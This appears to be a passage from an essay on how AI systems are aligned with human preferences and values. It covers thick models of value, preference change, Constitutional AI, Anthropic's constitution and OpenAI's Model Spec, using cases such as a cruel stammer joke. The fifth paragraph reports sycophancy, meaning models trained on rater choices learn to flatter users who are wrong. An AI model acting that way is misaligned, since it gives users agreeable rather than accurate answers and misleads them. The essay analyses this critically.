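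Kazeev and Phan object that if the people negotiating hold bad values, the agreement may endorse those values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that the victims of those values would refuse to agree. But whether the victims would be better off refusing depends on what happens if the talks fail, as it did for the weak man who handed over half his savings. If chatbots would go on mocking Tom until everyone reached an agreement, he might accept a standard that allowed a little mockery. To protect him, the negotiators would have to start from the position that nobody may mock him without his consent.

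A different approach is to give AI systems a richer description of what people care about. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference ordering mixes values with addiction, social pressure and passing impulses. Someone who scrolls through social media for hours may prefer to keep scrolling, in the economist's sense, while wanting closer friendships. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent why people care about something and how their values fit together. Like Bierbrauer, they think laundering preferences requires moral judgements from outside those preferences, for example about what counts as full information.

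Proponents of thick models acknowledge that these are still mostly theoretical. A more serious difficulty here is that the models are supposed to identify people's values without deciding which values anyone should hold. Such a model could help with a colleague who laughs at Tom only because everyone else does. It is less clear that it would help with Victor, whose wish to beat Nina is calm and considered. Either the model counts his cruelty as a value, or it excludes it because of what he wants. It should exclude it, but that requires judging what is worth valuing.

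Using an AI system can also change people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems help form the preferences they are supposed to satisfy, so developers should consider how people's values develop over time. A chatbot that often told cruel jokes might give its users a taste for them, and the users would then favour cruelty more strongly in later comparisons. A developer who only tried to satisfy preferences would have no reason to regret this, since the users would be getting more of what they wanted. Kanwal and Tran would check whether people endorse the change on reflection and whether the system manipulated them. These are good tests of whether users remain in control of their own tastes, but a change could pass both and still make someone crueller.

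Kazeev and Phan go furthest in rejecting preferences as a target. They argue that even coherent and widely shared preferences often harm the societies that hold them. Their main evidence about AI concerns sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong. Raters reward agreement more reliably than correction, so training on their choices produces flattery. Kazeev and Phan want developers to aim for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to measure both the competence and the limits by something other than approval. They would let preferences decide matters such as language and style, and any choice between values that stays within those limits.

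These limits exclude some cruel requests. A lawful assistant would not help Victor plan a beating or help anyone forge evidence against Tom. But the stammer joke is probably legal, need not contain a false statement, and could be skillful comedy. Kazeev and Phan say that further safety limits should remain for lawful but harmful answers. In Tom's case, only those further limits could exclude the joke, and they need a justification beyond accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

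The appeal to law also raises the problem of the patrol for runaway slaves again. Kazeev and Phan value the rule of law because predictable rules, applied equally, make cooperation possible, and they acknowledge that some laws are unjust. But an assistant that refused to help anybody break the law would still have refused to help the runaways. They also defend their limits as what people aspire to when they reflect on the kind of AI they want. If that is the reason for the limits, then the limits still rest on preferences, though informed and idealised ones, and Victor's reflections would count too.

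### What developers write down

Developers already add written rules to the comparisons. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI system judges answers against a list of principles, replacing some of the human raters. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that the list drew on the UN's declaration of human rights and on work by AI laboratories. One principle was to choose the answer least likely to seem harmful or offensive to people outside the West.

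The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is much longer and explains its reasons. In one of its examples, a user asks how to reset the password for an online bank account, and Claude should help. If the user says that the account is his grandmother's and that he wants to steal her money, Claude should refuse. Anthropic says that clear ill intent can be a reason to withhold help that Claude would otherwise give. It also wants Claude to care about the people its actions affect, not only those it talks to. The grandmother therefore matters even though she has rated none of Claude's answers.

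This is close to Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill, but it covers more cases than his filter did, because it protects the grandmother even if the grandson feels no malice and only needs the money.

OpenAI's rules rely more openly on rights. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, the company told models not to help users do wrong or violate other people's rights. A model could also refuse ordinary help to someone who had revealed such a purpose. OpenAI ranked instructions by authority, and users could not override the highest-ranking rules. Wanting very badly to hurt someone, or paying for the most expensive subscription, gave a user no additional claim to the model's help.

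Edelman and colleagues criticise both companies' use of written principles because ordinary language leaves too much open to interpretation. For example, a rule against offensive speech can lead an automated moderator to ban members of a minority who use a slur about themselves. Halpern and colleagues add that people must combine conflicting views to write a constitution, and that someone must use discretion when its principles conflict. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to let the public help write such principles, and it included only people in the United States.

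A model needs little discretion in the grandmother's case, since almost everyone agrees that stealing her savings is wrong. It needs more for the party joke, where it would have to judge whether Tom would laugh, whether the user means to hurt him, and how much a small humiliation matters compared with an adult's freedom to write what he likes. The survey respondents who disagreed about guardrails would probably disagree about this too. A developer who writes a rule for such cases is choosing between their moral views, and counting how many people hold each view would not show which is right.
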